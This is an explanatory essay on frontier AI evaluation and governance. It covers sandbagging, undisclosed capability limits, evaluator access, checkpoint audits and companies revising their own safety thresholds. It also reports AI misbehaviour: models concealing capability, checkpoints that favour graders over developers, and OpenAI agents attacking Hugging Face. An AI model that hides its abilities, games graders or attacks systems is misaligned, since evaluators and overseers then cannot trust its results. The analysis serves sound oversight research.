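Evaluators can test their methods for drawing out hidden ability on models whose hidden ability they already know, as Taylor and colleagues did. METR and Redwood Research recommend such checks. The checks would also give the designer an estimate of the share of hidden capability that the evaluator recovers, which determines the margin. But someone has to build the practice models, and models that start to underperform on their own may behave differently from them.

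### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Elicitation requires knowing which model, and which restrictions, the evaluator is testing. An episode in June 2026 showed how easily this can become unclear.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks some of the safeguards, was available only to trusted partners. If someone asked Fable for help with certain topics in biology or cybersecurity, a weaker model answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch. Fable itself answered requests about building the most advanced language models, but Anthropic had added measures that made its help less effective, and users saw no sign of this. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company disclosed this limit in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and expected it to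 affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Someone who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether Fable was bad at the task or Anthropic had limited it. This is worse for an evaluator than a refusal. OpenAI could estimate Astra's ability despite its refusals by counting them as correct answers, but a hidden limit produces no refusals to count.

Anthropic imposed the restriction because it worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some developers to break them. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also wanted to prevent foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up with the United States in chips and the software that runs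 on them.

The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible, and it apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction itself remained. Flagged requests would now go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, and developers who reached Fable through their own software would get a reason for each refusal. (The suspension of both models from June 12 was a separate matter. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it followed from US export controls, and access returned on July 1.)

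Anthropic had disclosed the limit and based its own assessment of the model's research ability on Mythos 5, so it wasn't trying to pass a test. But a dishonest developer could use the same technique to change how a model behaves without retraining it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that such changes are much easier to hide than changes to a model's training goals. A company can add or withdraw them quickly and apply them to very few people, even a single user, who could be an evaluator. Forethought proposes that companies promise not to use undisclosed limits, and that outsiders eventually check whether they keep the promise.

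Visible restrictions also made Fable hard to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered the questions Fable refused, and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Neither score measures Fable's own ability, but the gap between them shows that the safeguards greatly affect results on this test. If the restrictions had been hidden, testers would have seen only one score, with no sign that anything had affected it.

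### What each kind of access exposes

An evaluator that uses the public interface can discover narrow fitting by asking new kinds of question, but it can't see past the developer's filters. Other kinds of access reveal more:

| Access | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Narrow fitting, if the evaluator brings new tasks | Capability behind filters and refusals |
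| Version without safeguards | Capability behind filters and refusals | Capability that the developer or the model conceals |
| Fine-tuning | Concealment and narrow fitting, and how quickly a removed capability returns | Concealment on tasks that the evaluator can't demonstrate or grade |
| Earlier checkpoints | A fall in the score during training | Whether the fall was removal or concealment |
| Training records | What the developer trained the model to do, and why | How much of the capability is left |

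Removing a model's safeguards doesn't guarantee its full effort. For much of its biology testing, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5 that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. It still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the sensitive tasks, but Anthropic judged that this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic also expected the earlier version to be about as capable as the final one, though it hadn't compared them directly.

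Evaluators can compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to see what changed. If a model scored 45 at one checkpoint and 34 at the next, an evaluator could check the training records from that interval for signs that the developer left out virology texts or rewarded wrong answers to virology questions. Measuring how much of the capability remained would still require fine-tuning.

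MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, to give outsiders both kinds of access. Apollo is mainly concerned about models that pursue hidden goals. It expects signs of such goals to appear partway through training and then disappear from view before the developer finishes the model. In one Apollo experiment on checkpoints of an OpenAI model, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one.

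Apollo also wants outsiders to review each correction a developer makes during training and the reason for it. Each correction may be sensible by itself, but a developer that repeatedly responds to worrying reasoning by training on better-looking reasoning may end up with a model that only looks better. Retraining every model that fails a capability test could have the same effect.

Developers have been reluctant to let outsiders examine how they train their models. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose during training. Training data and methods are valuable trade secrets, but Apollo points out that financial auditors, chip manufacturers and security firms already handle comparably valuable information. Evaluators would also need large amounts of the models' raw reasoning to test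 checkpoints. To limit leaks, Apollo suggests that evaluators work on machines the developer controls, with restrictions on how much data can leave them.

Evaluators also have test questions they want to keep private. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions. Giving evaluators the weights would solve this, but the researchers behind a pilot project in the summer of 2026 knew of no case in which a developer had handed over a frontier model's weights to protect a test.

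In a pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose contents the parties can't read. Both sides first approved the code that would run there. Google then supplied encrypted weights, AVERI supplied encrypted questions, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. The encryption added less than 5% to the computation, so most of the burden came from legal agreements and checking code.

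AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure. AVERI also tested only a model small enough to run on one chip. The pilot protected the questions, but AVERI only questioned the model and didn't train it, so a model that conceals a capability would have passed as easily as it would outside the enclave. To use the method for elicitation, the two sides would have to agree on code that also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model.

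### What the rules require

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to requiring the kind of test described here. Its safety chapter calls for elicitation methods that match what realistic misusers could do and that reduce the risk of sandbagging. According to MINT Lab, signatories must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

How much access an evaluator needs is less clear. Prompting alone might be enough to measure the risk from a hosted model with no hidden capability, but the evaluation is supposed to establish whether the model has any. Fine-tuning access would be a safer minimum wherever a developer gains from a low score.

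In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest on outside checks. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from January 1, 2028, and to publish summaries. These audits assess compliance with the law rather than what a model can do. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test in its policy without learning whether anyone had tried to get the model's best performance.

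Anthropic already gives outside evaluators versions of its models with and without training to refuse harmful requests, and considers their findings when deciding whether to release a model. But Anthropic chooses the evaluators and the versions they receive, and a developer that wanted a low score could choose evaluators and versions likely to produce one.

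## Who commits to the cut-off, and what it is learned from

Elicitation makes it harder to hide a capability, but a developer that writes its own rule may not need to hide anything, because it can change the cut-off if its model fails. The threshold theorem excludes this case by assuming that Jury commits to a rule before Contestant moves.

Suppose that revising its policy would cost the developer in the running example $3 million in staff time and lost trust. With the cut-off at 28, training a model down from 45 would cost $17 million, which is more than passing is worth. Raising the cut-off to 45 would cost only $3 million and leave a profit of $12 million. A developer with a model at 90 could make the same profit by raising the cut-off to 90. Revision is therefore another way to pass for a fixed price, whatever the model's score, and a stricter cut-off does not prevent it. Protection has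 to come from something that makes revision expensive or slow, such as bad publicity, a board that can refuse, or a law.

But some revisions are justified. If better evidence moved the danger line from 40 to 50, a designer who kept the cut-off at 28 would needlessly fail models between 40 and 50, which are safe.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release any model with more than "medium" risk. Under the new version, it could release high-risk models after taking steps to reduce the danger, and it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. It also chose to address manipulation through its terms of service and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the update as a sharper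 focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for safeguards.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi rejects the argument for dropping persuasion. The old Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and thezvi doubts that society could cope with such a model even if people prepared for it. Manipulation returned in May 2026 as one of the four risk categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not defined tiers for it.

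In August 2026, OpenAI started another rewrite of its safety rules, after Astra had neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI applied the old rule to Astra and, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announced the possible Critical rating within a day of reaching that conclusion. This makes the timing less suspicious than it could look, given that the company was changing a rule that was about to restrict its own model.

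Anthropic published seven new versions of its policy between March 2025 and July 2026. Six of them changed a threshold or the protections that go with it:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the research threshold in two | To clarify which capabilities need more than the existing protections |
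| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse was more likely to come from users getting round safeguards |
| February 2026 | Separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the industry | If careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace |
| April 2026 | Specified that the research threshold refers to doubling overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
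| May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel weapons | To match the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Specified that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the research threshold, even if AI tools make it much faster than it would otherwise be | Such progress may simply continue rather than accelerate |

The April and July changes each settled an ambiguity in the way that makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic still determined that it had met the threshold in the November 10, 2026 filing that Zinner quotes. This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic was redefining the threshold to avoid meeting it, although a broader definition might have triggered the stronger measures earlier.

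A company can also become more lenient without changing its policy. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Without a fixed test or score, outsiders can't easily tell whether the standard has changed.

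### Whether companies should revise their own rules

GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for companies to be honest about their constraints than to make commitments they won't follow in practice. A threshold that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody and misleads anyone who plans around it. Tests can also become too easy, which is why OpenAI may retire two of its biology tests. Keeping their cut-offs only to honor a commitment would serve no purpose.

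The main argument against revision is that other people act on these promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". For deterrence, that impression matters more than the policy's exact terms, because a rule won't influence how people train a model if they expect the company to relax it.

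At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the governance framework and presents important ones to board members. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days of the update.

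Neither procedure includes a waiting period. A waiting period would make revising the cut-off less useful for rescuing a failed model. Suppose passing is worth $1 million a month for a year. If a looser cut-off took effect only after nine months, the developer would gain $3 million from it, no more than the revision costs. Stricter cut-offs could still apply immediately, but a justified loosening would also have to wait nine months.

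Anthropic already makes a similar promise about its safety roadmap, saying it will try not to weaken the roadmap's goals simply because it can't achieve them. It could make the same promise about its thresholds.

### When the rule changes faster than the models

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that frequent revision can reverse the order of play. If the designer updates the rule less often than people change their data, people respond to the current rule, as in the theorem. If the designer updates it much more often, people know that the current rule won't last, so they choose their data to influence the designer's next update. For example, drivers for ride-hailing apps have logged off together to trigger higher fares, then logged back on.

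This reversal can benefit both sides. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, the designer predicts an outcome from people's data, and people want the prediction to be high. Suppose there is one visible feature, each unit of it truly adds 1 to the outcome, and everyone can inflate it by up to 2 units. Their formulas then give these results:

| Who moves first | Inflation | Weight the designer gives the feature | Designer's loss | Increase in the prediction |
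|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When people move first, they inflate the feature less, because inflating it more would lead the designer to give it less weight. The designer predicts more accurately, and people still receive higher predictions. The example is rather special, though, because everyone inflates the feature by the same amount. A designer who could subtract a constant from every prediction would cancel the effect, whoever moved first.

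Zrnic and colleagues also assume that the designer reacts in order to predict accurately. A company that revises its own cut-off might instead react so that it can release its model, and then faster revision makes the rule weaker. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in less than five months in 2026. The rule would have changed during the development of a model that took longer than that.

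An independent regulator that reacts quickly has a different problem, because a developer can move first and profit from the reaction, as the drivers did. Suppose a developer submits several safe models that score 35 and lets them fail the cut-off of 28. The regulator sees that the rule is too strict and raises the cut-off to 40. The developer can then get a dangerous model that scores 45 past the new cut-off for a little over $5 million.

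### How many labelled models the theorem needs

Even a designer who keeps to the rule has to know where the danger line is. In the version of the theorem without perfect information, the designer learns it from labelled examples. Let m be the number of examples, ε the amount by which the error rate may exceed the lowest achievable one, and δ the chance that the method misses this target. For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues guarantee success if

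2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

For an excess error of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, so the right-hand side is 0.0125. With 395,300 examples, the first term is about 0.0114 and the second about 0.0011, which add up to just under 0.0125. The designer therefore needs roughly 400,000 labelled models. If each of the twelve developers in METR's survey released a new frontier model every month, collecting that many would take more than 2,700 years.

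This is a worst-case guarantee that covers every possible pattern of labels, and it is very conservative. It requires nearly 12,000 examples even for an excess error of 50 points, although a designer could achieve that error by giving every model the same verdict, whichever is right more often.

An easier problem needs far fewer examples. Suppose a single line separates safe models from dangerous ones, and the designer estimates its position as that of the most dangerous model known to be safe. Then 29 randomly chosen models are enough for a 95% chance of misclassifying at most 10% of future ones. The estimate misclassifies more than 10% only if none of the 29 is among the 10% of models just below the true line, which has a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. Twelve developers each releasing four models a year would supply 29 models in about seven months. But these would not be a random sample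 of future models, because newer models tend to be more capable.

The bigger problem is that nobody observes the labels. Each label should record whether releasing the model without extra safeguards would have been unsafe. But a dangerous model may cause no harm after release, either because its safeguards work or because no capable attacker tries to use it. Even 100 releases without a catastrophe would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with a 3% chance of catastrophe per release. At 48 releases a year, that would mean more than one catastrophe a year on average. OpenAI's governance framework counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so waiting for enough positive examples would be unacceptable.

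### What takes the place of labels

Developers instead start from threat models, which describe who might cause harm, what steps they would have to take and where an AI model could help. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model meets the threshold if it can replace that specialist at every stage from designing the weapon to spreading it. Evaluators can use the threat model to decide which skills to test, but it could be wrong about what limits such teams.

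Threat models also need a baseline. Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, while OpenAI's threshold for known threats compares novices with people using the tools of 2021. Fixing the year is sensible because, if evaluators compared each model with the one before it, each increase in danger could look small while the total kept growing.

Expert judgement then connects the threat model to test results. OpenAI first runs automated tests with performance levels set in advance, then adds evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". A low score on some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. This approach makes sense when scores are honest, but if capabilities are concealed, a low score is weaker evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI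 partly allows for this by treating its results as lower bounds and, when in doubt, counting a model as over the threshold.

Outside experts could check these judgements. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers who understand how tests can mislead, have no financial interest in the company and don't depend on its goodwill. But it requires a review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic itself assesses whether a model has crossed that threshold.

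An uplift trial comes closest to measuring a label directly, but it needs many participants. Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task without the model and 20% complete it with the model's help. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial needs about 200 people in each group. The result applies to one model and a harmless substitute for the real task. Someone still has to decide whether the increase makes release unsafe. If the model conceals its ability, the participants won't benefit from it and the trial will underestimate the danger.

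The danger line depends on judgement, so it should move when that judgement improves. But a revision made for convenience can look much like an honest one. The designer can make the difference easier to see by publishing the danger line separately from the margin that allows for gaming. For example, a new finding about what novices struggle with in the laboratory may justify moving the danger line, but it doesn't justify shrinking the margin.

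### When several companies respond to each other

The theorem has one Contestant, whereas AI companies also respond to each other. OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals lets OpenAI loosen its own rule after another company's release. If every developer had such a clause, once one released a critical-risk model, all the others could consider doing the same. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' protections, and to delay its models if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all frontier competitors can contain catastrophic risk, so the promise lapses if even one of them is careless.

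Rules can also have unexpected effects when one company builds on another's model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game with two firms:

1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both firms.
2. The firms agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The upstream firm builds a general-purpose model and chooses its safety level, at a cost equal to the square of that level.
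4. The downstream firm adapts the model and can make it safer, at a cost equal to the square of the increase.

In their example, revenue equals the final safety level. Without regulation, the firms split revenue equally and each adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.50 and each firm earns a profit of 0.1875. Setting a minimum of 0.49 for the downstream firm alone lowers final safety to 0.49, even though the product was already safer than that without regulation. The upstream firm can rely on the downstream firm to reach the minimum, so it no longer has to invest enough to bring the product to 0.50. It also gets about 88% of the revenue in the new agreement, so its profit nearly doubles to 0.37, while the downstream firm's profit falls to zero.

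Other minimums can do more damage. If the firms always split the revenue equally, Laufer and colleagues' formulas give these results:

| Downstream minimum | Upstream minimum | Safety added upstream | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.38 | None | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.49 | None | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | None | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

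Any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. At 0.38, the upstream firm can invest nothing and still collect half the revenue, or 0.19, which is slightly more than its original profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak downstream minimum makes the product less safe whenever both firms get a share of the revenue.

Both firms do better in the last row than with no regulation. Final safety doubles, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms would have gained from investing more together without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do so, and the regulation commits them both.

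The Californian and European rules discussed earlier apply to developers of general-purpose models, so they don't backfire in this way. Regulation could backfire if a regulator tested only finished products, such as a coding assistant that a small company had built on someone else's open-weight model. The small company might also be unable to make up for safety work that the upstream developer hadn't done, such as filtering the training data. Laufer and colleagues assume that the regulator can see the product's actual safety. If the regulator sees only a score, the small company could meet the minimum by concealing the dangerous capability, and the product's actual safety could still be below that minimum.
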